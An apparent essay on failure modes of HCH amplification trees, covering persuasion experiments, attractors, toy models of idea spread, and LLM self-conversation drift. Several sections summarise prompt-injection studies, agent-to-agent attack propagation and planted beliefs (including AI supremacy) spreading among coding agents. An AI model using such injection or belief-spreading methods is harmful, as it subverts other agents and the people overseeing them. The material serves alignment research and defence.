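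Real queries are correlated, because many nodes will ask much the same thing, such as whether later lives count for less. If each question comes up a hundred times, 10⁹ queries contain only 10⁷ different questions. The expected number of harmful encounters is still ten, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance that a hundred or so nodes turn at once. Some subjects are also more hazardous than others, according to Udell, and contested moral questions are probably among them.

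Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger set. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A turned node or a scheming donor would break that assumption by choosing queries on purpose.

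The answer at the top may be uncorrupted even after ten encounters. In a tree with ten levels and ten subquestions per node, nine nodes in ten are at the bottom, nine steps from the top. If each node has a 50% chance of accepting a bad reply and passing its influence up, an attack at the bottom reaches the top 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten attacks does is about 2%. If the chance at each step is 90%, the chance that at least one of the ten reaches the top is over 99%. Christiano assumes that one hostile node corrupts everything built on its answer, which amounts to a 100% chance at each step. The risk to the top answer therefore depends heavily on how well a node can resist a persuasive reply from below.

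### Whether text can change what people value

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

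The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims. When they told the newer of two versions of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make up information became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most for persuasion. A tree is unusually well placed to handle many claims because Hugh can send each factual one to a separate copy for checking, which the participants could not do. He has no comparable check for a claim about how much present people matter.

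In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Among people who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. When the experimenters limited the AI to about 50 words per message and human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it.

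Advice can influence moral judgments even when it comes without reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 subjects whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The subjects first read advice for or against pushing, with or without supporting reasons. The table shows the percentage who then judged that pushing was right.

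| Source of the advice | Reasons included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "A moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Giving reasons made no measurable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma uncomfortable and welcome any way out. The result is evidence against the idea that short messages are safe because they leave no room for argument. But the study used a five-minute online task about a famously awkward case, so it is weak evidence about people who spend a day on a question and expect manipulation.

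Two smaller experiments looked at whether moral changes last. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot built to reason from either duties or consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles, and two weeks later the groups still differed by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers.

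In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot pushed 53 people's moral judgements against their initial leanings. On a nine-point scale of wrongness, ratings that began low rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and ratings that began high fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes persisted after two weeks. The participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed its influence. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, extreme ratings drifting back by chance could produce similar changes. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out, but the sample is so small that the size of the effect is uncertain.

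These people still answered in good faith, but with slightly different values, which does not meet Udell's definition of an adversarial question. In the charity's tree, though, a slight difference is enough to send the money to the bed nets. An exemplar who had been warned might do better than members of the public, but Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

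### Harmful instructions that pass between AI agents

A practical tree would consist of models, which researchers can attack thousands of times. The usual method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as information. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Some strategies worked on several families of models, and the ten copies in a tree have even more in common than those families do.

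A successful entry also had to keep the agent's final reply free of any sign of the attack. This matches weak HCH, where a node's questioner sees only its answer. The rates are an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they wanted. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

Harmful instructions can also travel from agent to agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Among three older models, all told to reject unauthorised requests, the highest success rates were 43% for instructions in outside material and 31% for instructions in messages between agents. Attaching a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message cut the rate between agents to 2.8%. Adding three more defences, which screened messages, limited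 each agent's tools and watched for unusual traffic, cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

The signatures would help a tree less than these figures suggest. A signature proves which node wrote a message, so it stops forgeries, but a Hugh who has sincerely changed his mind will sign his bad answer too. Paul and Nandy also used a fixed set of attacks, and they cite a survey in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

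Agents that resist attacks individually can still form an unsafe group. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting harmful prompts, but harmful influence still spread through messages between the robots, with an infectiousness score of 0.62. GPT-4o scored 91.2 for resistance and 0.76 for infectiousness. The resistance scores measured how the models handled direct attacks, whereas the robots were receiving messages from their own team.

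In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a planted goal reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in larger simulations running on GPT-5.6 Luna, although the assistants worked for different users and had no direct contact. The longest chains had eight steps, one fewer than the path from the bottom of the ten-level tree to the top. The main attack relied on internet access, which a tree's operators could withhold.

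The closest parallel to a Hugh turned against its task is in *Mind Viruses* by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026). They gave one of six coding agents a belief and a drive to spread it, in wording that a language model had refined over many generations. The agent could reach the others only by sending messages. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. More benign ideas, such as concern for the welfare of AI, spread much more widely. In a tree that reasons about ethics, an attack that appeals to a node's conscience may therefore get past defences that stop an obviously malicious one.

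A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The idea also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass it to the rest. A tree has many such bottlenecks, since a node's answer goes only to the node that asked for it. In some trials, though, the middle agent still passed the idea on.

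## Ideas that spread through the tree without an attacker

In those experiments, somebody planted a message meant to spread. An idea can also spread when every node is trying to help. Hugh finds a thought gripping and mentions it in his answer. The Hugh who reads that answer has the same tastes, so he probably mentions it too. After enough of these exchanges, the answer at the top may depend more on what Hugh likes to pass on than on the question about nets and floods.

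Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher who wrote about HCH in 2021, thinks attractors describe the danger better than attacks do. In a reply to Udell, he argued that attacks are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless someone powerful is looking for them. Attractors can spread without anyone looking for them, because people already repeat whatever appeals to them. These ideas are also easier to remove, since a change to the system can eliminate one. Udell agreed, and said he had mostly been imagining written equivalents of seizure-inducing lights.

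### Attractors in questions and in answers

Steiner's strict definition of an attractor is a set of messages, small compared with all possible messages, where reading any one always leads the reader to write another from the set. The simplest example is the empty message, provided the person does nothing unless asked. Very sad text would be another, if reading it reliably made people write more of it. Careful reasoning might be one too, if good answers help their readers write good answers.

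Steiner's idea is looser than a solution to Christiano's equation, R[J] = J. One of his readers suggested picturing the oracle as a table that lists a reply to every possible message. A person with access to the table answers every message, and their answers make a new table. A solution to the equation is a table that this procedure leaves unchanged. Since messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many tables, so if the person's answers don't vary at random, the procedure must eventually settle on one table or repeat a cycle of them. Steiner replied that he was more interested in whether some property of the answers a person reads, such as their tone, turns up in the answer the person writes. For example, the answers in the table could all be sad in every round, even if the wording of each one kept changing.

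Messages travel both down and up a tree, and attractors work differently in each direction. On the way down, the first subquestion a node asks, before it has heard any replies, depends only on the question the node received. The sequence of first subquestions therefore comes from applying one function repeatedly, which is the situation that the mathematics of attractors describes. For the tree to finish, every such sequence has to reach a node that asks nothing, but some might never do so. Steiner imagines a person who, when asked about malaria vaccines, asks a copy about anti-malarial drugs, and when asked about the drugs, asks a copy about vaccines. A tree that does finish can still have attractors along the way, with each node writing a sad question until one asks nothing.

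Answers are more complicated, because a node's answer depends on the question, on all the replies and on its own thinking. There is almost certainly no small set of replies that would make Hugh answer with another member of the set regardless of the question. Steiner therefore defines a probable attractor, a set of messages such that a person who reads one will very likely write another, given some probability distribution over everything else that influences them. A probable attractor can have a limited lifetime. If each reader has a 90% chance of staying within the set, a chain of messages stays in it for nine steps 39% of the time and for a hundred steps almost never. But if the chance of escape shrinks from 1/4 at the first step to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chain has an even chance of staying in the set forever.

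Steiner isn't sure how common probable attractors are. A little random noise usually leaves a process's attractors roughly in place, which suggests they are common. But they might be rare, since an opponent who could choose the disturbances would need only a few well-placed ones to break most patterns. The noisy process seems closer to a tree of well-meaning Hughs, because the ordinary variety of questions isn't designed to break patterns. Steiner also says that attractors explain little unless they are fairly large and the tree is deep enough for messages to converge. If every question led to its own tiny attractor, knowing this wouldn't help predict the answer at the top.

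### Messages that survive small changes

An attractor has to repair itself. Each node writes its own answer, so a message changes a little at every step, and it will die out unless readers tend to bring it back into shape. A pattern of flashing lights tuned to make the viewer reproduce it would be a terrible attractor, because one badly copied flash could ruin it. An idea that appeals to people can survive a clumsy paraphrase. Steiner concludes that the strongest attractors will look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, and he suggests four kinds:

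- Ways of framing a problem. If the question to Hugh describes the grant as a choice between present and future people, he thinks about the claims of present people and frames his own subquestions in the same way. Had the question been about the reliability of flood forecasts, he would just as readily have thought about those.
- Ideas that spread through normal reasoning, such as a convincing argument that the tree should be doing something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important to leave out.
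- Styles and emotions. Steiner wondered if anyone had data on a game of "emotional telephone", and experimenters have since tested people and models in chains of this sort.
- Messages that get past a sensible resolution not to pass them on, such as a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory.

Only the last is clearly bad in itself. A framing may be good, and an argument that the tree should be doing something else may be correct. Steiner worries that long-lived messages will have some features that come from human psychological weaknesses rather than good reasoning, and that these messages will push nodes into unusual states of mind in which their work gets worse. He compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise hard for it. He also sees no reason to expect a single attractor that contains all good reasoning, since good reasoning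 about river levels looks unlike good reasoning about promises. But a gripping idea about catastrophe can fit into the answer to almost any question.

### Selection without bad intentions

In 2022, John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, described how a tree could select among such messages without anyone intending it to. Suppose a node far down ignores its question and replies that whoever asked the question at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument attached. If the argument is compelling, whether or not it is right, the node above passes it on. In an exponentially large tree, many nodes will send messages of this kind, and each parent decides which to repeat. A message that reaches the top has been selected many times over because Hugh felt he should pass it on. Wentworth compares this to markets, where firms whose habits make money survive even if nobody in them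 adopted those habits for the money.

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was borrowing intuitions from human institutions, whose members want different things. Economic theories about why firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, depend on those differences, and most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear if everyone shared one goal. The copies of Hugh all share a goal, and the tree can use as many of them as it likes to coordinate the rest, which real organisations can't afford to do with their staff.

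Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a household whose members trusted one another completely but, early in the pandemic, spent hours each week negotiating which outings to allow. They eventually scrapped the rules and had each person pay the house a dollar for every "microcovid" of risk, a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The arguments mostly stopped, because everyone could now see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which they had been struggling to work out. Dai accepted that gathering such information takes work even when people share goals, but said that a tree with unlimited labour could do that work. He asked why aligned interests and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough.

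That is a fair question about bureaucracy in general, and Wentworth didn't fully answer it. Selection among ideas is a separate matter because it can happen without a conflict of interest, as long as sincere readers are more likely to repeat some messages than others. Wentworth gives a plausible source of such differences: honest people reflexively play down evidence against their own answers. An answer that leaves out this evidence is usually more convincing, so it spreads further. Adding more Hughs helps if they check such answers, but each of them might also come up with a gripping idea.

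### A toy model

A small model, with invented numbers, shows when selection of this kind matters. Let p be the chance that a node comes up with a certain idea unprompted, b the number of copies each node consults, and s the chance that a node adopts the idea from any one copy that reports it. Let qₙ be the chance that a node n levels above the bottom passes the idea on. At the bottom, q₀ = p. Above that,

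qₙ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s·qₙ₋₁)ᵇ

A node stays free of the idea only if it doesn't think of the idea on its own, which has probability 1 − p, and none of its b copies persuades it. Each copy holds the idea and persuades the node with probability s·qₙ₋₁. The model assumes that the copies are independent.

While the idea is rare, the formula is close to qₙ = p + bs·qₙ₋₁, so the idea's spread depends on whether bs is above or below 1. If b = 10 and s = 0.05, then bs is 0.5 and the share of nodes with the idea settles at p(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 2p. If s = 0.2, then bs is 2 and the share doubles at each level until it approaches 84%. The table assumes ten subquestions per node and an idea that occurs unprompted to one Hugh in a million. The ten-level tree is the one with 1.1 billion nodes, and its top is nine steps above the bottom.

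| Chance of adopting the idea from one copy (s) | bs | Chance that the top of a ten-level tree has the idea | Chance at the top of a very deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 88% | 99.9% |

With s = 0.2, the idea needs about twenty levels to take over. The chance is 6% fifteen levels above the bottom, 52% at nineteen and 81% at twenty-two. A tree that deep, with ten subquestions per node, would have more than 10²⁰ nodes, but Christiano's training scheme reaches that depth without building the tree. Each round of distillation adds one level, so twenty rounds are enough.

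The share of nodes with the idea doubles at each level up the tree, even though the number of nodes with it falls. A node's answer goes to only one parent, so with s = 0.2 the number with the idea falls about fivefold per level, while the total number of nodes falls tenfold. In the ten-level tree, about a thousand nodes at the bottom come up with the idea, and each one's copy has about one chance in two million of reaching the top. Including copies that start higher up, the total chance that the idea reaches the top is 0.1%.

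The model also reproduces Wentworth's contest between a common, dull idea and a rare, gripping one. One Hugh in a thousand has the dull idea unprompted, and it spreads with s = 0.12. One in a hundred million has the gripping idea unprompted, and it spreads with s = 0.5. Although the dull idea starts out 100,000 times as common, the two are about equally likely at the top of a ten-level tree, at 2.5% and 2.4%. With two more levels, the dull idea reaches 3.7% and the gripping one 44%. This calculation treats each idea separately, and the gripping one should do even better if a parent has room for only one of them.

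Questions can spread an idea much faster, because a node has one parent but ten children. If a Hugh with five levels below him uses a certain framing in every subquestion, and each copy adopts it and does the same, 111,110 copies will share it. The ten copies who reply to him will then all take the framing for granted.

### Waiting for a second report

One repair is to have each node ignore an idea unless two separate subtrees report it. Write x for s·qₙ₋₁. The formula becomes

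qₙ = 1 − (1 − p)[(1 − x)ᵇ + bx(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹]

The bracket is now the chance that at most one copy makes a persuasive report. When x is small and b is 10, qₙ is about p + 45x². With p at one in a million and s = 0.2, the second term raises qₙ by less than one part in 500,000, so the idea stays at one node in a million at every level, whereas under the original rule it reached 84%. Even if all the nodes at the bottom started with the idea, its share would drop to 62% one level up, then to 36%, 16% and 4%.

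More gripping ideas are harder to stop. With s = 0.5, an idea fades if fewer than about 12% of the nodes at some level hold it, but above 12% it grows until 99% of nodes hold it. If more than about 2.6% of Hughs have the idea unprompted, the steady supply of new cases pushes it past 12%. So the rule works very well against a strange thought that occurs to one Hugh in a million, but is nearly useless against a tempting one that occurs to one in twenty. The mistakes Hugh is most prone to will be common across the tree, because all the nodes share his habits of mind.

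The two reports also have to be independent. If the question already contained the framing, both subtrees started with it, and their agreement means little. Having two different nodes phrase the question separately could reduce this risk, but a node that has already adopted the framing is likely to brief both in those terms.

The repair also requires much more work. Copies usually work on different subquestions, so a node has to ask each subquestion twice to get two reports. If every node in the ten-level tree does that, the bottom level grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. And the rule discards good ideas that are hard to think of as well as gripping errors. If one Hugh in a million notices a real flaw in the usual argument for discounting future lives, the rule discards his insight. That is a serious loss for a tree whose purpose is to find out what Hugh would conclude after far more thought.

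### What changes when every node is the same person

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, gave perhaps the best defence of the tree in her reply to Steiner. She argued that if people could plausibly solve a problem themselves, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them, given more time, would solve it too. If the imitation gets stuck in a strange attractor, so would the people. She was discussing AI safety research, but the argument also applies to ethics. Hugh is already subject to fads and gripping arguments, and he would meet them all if he thought about the charity for a thousand years.

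Steiner agreed that an ordinary life has probable attractors, but he thought a tree would have worse ones for three reasons. All its nodes have the same psychology. Each node receives only a short message, whereas a person remembers nearly everything they knew the day before. And each node is expected to return an answer, while Hugh doesn't have to produce one at the end of each day.

Kosoy rejected the last point because the copies decide for themselves what counts as an answer. She imagined asking for the most useful thoughts one could have in a million rounds. A node with one round left thinks as well as it can and writes down the result. Any other node asks a copy for the best thoughts from one round fewer, then studies and improves them. This is a chain rather than a tree, so b is 1 in the toy model, and a rare idea's share settles at about p/(1 − s). If p is one in a million and each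 reader has a 99% chance of keeping the idea when the previous one held it, the share levels off at 0.01%. If readers never drop the idea, a chain of a million has a 63% chance of picking it up. Researchers who build on each other's work therefore need to be able to drop ideas, at least occasionally.

Kosoy's chain also deals with part of the problem of short messages, but each copy spends much of its time learning what the last one knew. She admitted that reading your own notes is slower than remembering, and that notes leave out some of the intuitions behind them. Those intuitions probably include the writer's half-formed doubts. A reader who gets the conclusion without the doubts is more likely to adopt it, which means a higher s in the toy model. But short messages also leave less room for persuasion, as Udell argued, so their overall effect on s is unclear.

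The copies' shared psychology matters more. Suppose one person in ten is susceptible to an idea and adopts it half the time from any node that reports it, while everyone else ignores it. In a tree whose nodes are different people chosen at random, the average value of s is 0.05 and the idea stays at about 2p. In a tree of copies, nine exemplars in ten are immune, but if Hugh is susceptible, s is 0.5 at every node and the idea reaches the top of a ten-level tree 88% of the time. If there are thirty such ideas, and people's susceptibilities to them are independent, 96% of exemplars are susceptible to at least one. An enormous tree is also likely to find an idea Hugh is susceptible to, because some copy of him will think of it.

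Kosoy's solution was to use many people. A tree could include the whole community of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, but not the whole world, because a hostile AI would then probably get in too. Other contributors pointed out that the exemplar can be a small team and needn't be the same at every level. Mixing people helps against personal weaknesses but does little against ideas that appeal to almost everyone, which Steiner expects to be the strongest. Mixing people also changes the question the tree answers. If half the nodes think that promises matter most and the other half care only about the number of lives, the answer about the charity is no longer what Hugh would conclude on reflection.

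Choosing a careful exemplar may help less than it seems. Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch for ideas that spread because they are catchy. He expected them to refuse to work as a bureaucracy, and to do better as something like a society, with small teams, a forum for sharing results and bounties for solving problems. But he distrusted his own optimism, because he expected that most people think an organisation of their own copies would outperform existing ones, and that most of them are wrong.

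### Experiments as a brake

Someone in the same discussion suggested that the problem comes from a lack of contact with the world, and asked what would happen if each node were a person with a laboratory. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. Contact with the world should certainly make false claims less appealing when a node can test them. If the catastrophe message includes a prediction that the river will flood every five years, Hugh can have someone check the records, and s might drop from 0.2 to 0.05. In the toy model, an idea takes over at 0.2 but never starts to spread at 0.05.

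Wentworth cautioned that people tend to avoid tests they expect to go against them, and when a test does go against them, they look for someone else's mistake. In a tree, the nodes best at shifting blame would have their answers passed on.

In the charity's case, experiments have a more basic limit. Hugh can learn from records and measurements how often the river floods or how long a bed net lasts, but not whether a life counts for less because the person will live later. A tree with good laboratories would remove gripping errors of fact but not gripping errors about value, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be moral ones. Steiner expected that a person looking for arguments to change their whole philosophical outlook would mostly be sent attractors, which makes the result partly a matter of philosophical luck.

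### When a pattern has a goal

Attractors such as sad text or a framing need no goal. Christiano has considered the worse possibility that selection inside a very large tree might produce patterns that behave as though they had goals. He pictured 10¹⁰⁰ people, among whom selection for ideas that spread should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Natural selection favoured whatever reproduced, and it eventually produced creatures that plan. Selection among messages might similarly favour ones that lead nodes to act strategically, for example by telling each reader how to word the idea for the next and which objections to expect. Even if every Hugh involved were sincere, the pattern across many of them could still work like a plan to persuade the node at the top.

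Evolution had billions of generations to accumulate small improvements. A tree of 10¹⁰⁰ nodes with ten subquestions each is only about a hundred levels deep, so an idea has about a hundred chances to improve on its way up. But mutations are random, whereas a Hugh who rewrites a message may see how to make it more convincing and do so in good faith. It is unclear whether a hundred such revisions could produce anything like a plan. Strong HCH would allow many more revisions, because copies can go on talking to one another.

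Christiano treats this as part of the larger question of whether HCH has a property he calls ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property, roughly, if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He argues in *Towards formalizing universality* that whether iterated amplification produces an aligned system depends largely on whether HCH has it. Applied to the tree, the idea is that a pattern that succeeds by exploiting Hugh's pride in some sense contains the information that his pride is exploitable. If the tree as a whole is better informed than any pattern inside it, another part of the tree can discover and report this.

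That would be a good defence against a strategy, but a weaker one against Steiner's milder attractors. A self-perpetuating sad tone contains no facts about how to manipulate Hugh, so a search for hidden knowledge might find nothing wrong with it. Steiner similarly says that tools for inspecting trained models might catch a model that is explicitly working out how to make an idea spread, but not one that has picked up the pattern by imitating people.

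Steiner adds that training can make matters worse. A model that learns to predict what people will write does best when people are predictable. If those people read the model's earlier outputs, training may reward outputs that push them into a state of mind where their next words are easy to guess, such as an attractor. He thinks trainers could avoid this by having real people, rather than earlier models, produce a large share of the training examples, but he expects that to be expensive.

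## Experiments on how ideas drift and spread in chains and groups

The toy model takes as given how often Hugh has an idea unprompted and how readily he adopts it from a copy, but it leaves out how the content changes as each copy retells it. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed a chain of learners, each of whom forms a belief from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. They proved that if the learners reason by Bayes' rule, then whatever examples started the chain, the beliefs in it eventually follow the learners' prior, meaning how probable they thought each belief before seeing any examples.

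Suppose each Hugh in a chain holds one of two principles. The partial principle gives neighbours a stronger claim to help than strangers, and the impartial principle doesn't. Before he reads anything, Hugh gives the partial principle an 80% chance of being right. Each Hugh then reads one verdict on an invented rescue case, written by the Hugh before him. A partial Hugh writes a verdict for the neighbours 75% of the time, and an impartial Hugh does so 25% of the time. A Hugh who reads a verdict for the neighbours should therefore give the partial principle a probability of

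0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 92%

and one who reads a verdict for the strangers should give it 57%. He picks a principle at random with those probabilities and writes a verdict for the next Hugh. If the chain starts with an impartial Hugh, the next one is partial 66% of the time, the one after him 78%, and the one after that 80%, where it stays.

The chain settles there because a Hugh whose principle follows the prior writes exactly the mixture of verdicts that the next Hugh expects, so the updates cancel out on average. In symbols, for a principle h and a verdict d,

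Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

Clearer examples slow the drift but don't change where it ends. If each Hugh's verdict matches his principle 95% of the time, the chance that a Hugh is partial is 21% one step after the impartial start, 63% after five steps and 76% after ten, and it still approaches 80%.

The proof assumes that all the learners share a prior, as copies of Hugh would, know how verdicts depend on principles, see only the previous learner's examples, and pick beliefs in proportion to their probability. The last assumption matters a lot, because if every Hugh simply picks the likelier principle, a mild leaning can become universal or disappear. In the 75% case he is partial whatever he reads, so the whole chain is partial after one step. In the 95% case he believes whatever verdict he gets, and the chain drifts towards an even split. *Searching for Structure* (2024) was designed in the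 hope that weak biases grow strong over generations. In it, language models learn part of an invented language from earlier models and teach it to later ones.

The theorem is a worry for anyone using a tree to find out what Hugh would conclude after far more thought, because a chain of Hughs who learn only from one another ends up with the opinions he started with. Fresh evidence can prevent this on questions of fact, but on a question of value we have to hope that thinking itself supplies something new, such as an argument nobody in the chain had considered. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the learners already know every hypothesis and what each one implies. How far it applies to moral reflection depends on how often reflection turns up new considerations rather than only rearranging old leanings.

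Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction on people, also in 2007. Students learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and in chains of nine, each student's predictions became the next student's training examples. The chains started from a straight rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, and most ended at the rising line.

This experiment measures self-repair, the tendency of a message to return to a typical form after each retelling. It doesn't test whether such messages arise spontaneously, because the experimenters supplied the starting examples, or whether students would choose to adopt them, because each student had to learn whatever the last one produced. Unlike these students, a node in a tree also sees the question, receives messages from several copies, and may reject them.

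### The telephone game with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts down chains of 50 language-model calls. Each call received the previous call's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used six models, three instructions and 20 human-written starting texts, and ran each combination five times, for 1,800 chains in total. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

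To measure how strongly an attractor pulls, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of the chain from its score at the start. Suppose texts that start at reading levels of 8 and 16 years of schooling end at 10 and 14. The line's slope is 0.5, so 50 steps halve a text's distance from 12, and a text that starts at 12 would stay there. The attractor's position is 12, and its strength is one minus the slope, or 0.5. At a strength of 1, the starting score would make no difference to the final score.

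Toxicity fell fastest and had the strongest attractors, with nearly all texts soon scoring close to zero. Positivity hardly changed when the models only rephrased, but it shifted under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The result of one step did not reliably predict the rest of the chain. Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

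The instruction had a large effect on attractor strength. "Continue" produced stronger attractors than "take inspiration", which produced stronger ones than "rephrase". Training a model to follow instructions strengthened the attractor for toxicity and weakened the one for difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggest that this kind of training strengthens attractors where people's preferences are strong and uniform. They count any slope between −1 and 1 as an attractor, a loose criterion that every combination of model, instruction and property met, so the differences in strength are more informative.

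Like the study with bars, this one measures only self-repair, since every call had to work with the text it got and pass something on. The calls also had no question to answer, but the finding about instructions probably carries over to trees. A copy asked to multiply 2,000 by 1.2 has no freedom in its answer, while a copy asked whether later lives count for less has about as much as a model told to continue a text. Moral subquestions should therefore drift towards Hugh's habits more than arithmetic ones.

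Papadopoulos and colleagues, who planted beliefs that spread among coding agents, also ran chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an agent carrying a belief exchanged messages with a fresh one, and the experimenters then wiped the conversation. The belief survived only if the fresh agent had written it into its own files. Something usually kept spreading, but often it was no longer the original belief. One message urged agents to write down their stance on AI rights and to honour each mind they met. After several steps, only the part about honouring minds remained. Another message, about AI's dependence on American technology, turned into remarks about the operating system.

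Agents who retold a belief in their own words made it easier for other agents to accept, much as Steiner predicted. The versions that lasted mostly told each agent to copy the text word for word, which is a fragile way to survive in a tree where every node writes its own answer. Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mainly because they focused on the task and never mentioned them. These chains measure adoption and self-repair but not how such messages first arise, since the experimenters wrote or bred every message.

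Some influences have no self-repair and fade as they spread. In *Thought Virus*, researchers biased one of six agents towards a concept by adding unrelated words to its prompt. In two layouts, the bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent, but later agents still mentioned the concept more often than usual.

### Where two copies end up when they talk

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations in which two instances of Claude Opus 4 talked freely. In 90% to 100% of them, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and later wrote spiritual or poetic messages. By the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and some had dwindled to emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per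 conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had emerged without intentional training.

Nobody planted the theme, so these conversations are evidence of spontaneous origin as well as self-repair. They are structured more like strong HCH than weak HCH, because both speakers see everything said so far and each reply adds to it. The speakers also had no question to settle, which seems to matter. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, including some that asked it for harmful behaviour.

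When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, while they were still discussing philosophy and gratitude and had not reached the spiritual stage. A node in weak HCH returns one answer and stops, so it should be much less exposed to this kind of drift than two copies that keep talking.

Later models end up in other states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for 200 conversations per model, again of 30 turns each.

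| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Messages shrink to single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Messages shrink to single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Bliss had disappeared among the models tested from the 4.5 generation onwards. Newer training replaced one typical ending with another, and the most capable model in the table still got stuck, though more articulately. The main topic also changed, from consciousness in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to uncertainty in about half of Mythos Preview's.

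Models from more than one company reach the bliss state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached a spiritual or purely symbolic stage in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Sonnet 4.5's result doesn't necessarily contradict the disappearance of bliss, because the two sets of figures use different definitions and Anthropic's summary has no figures for Sonnet 4.5.

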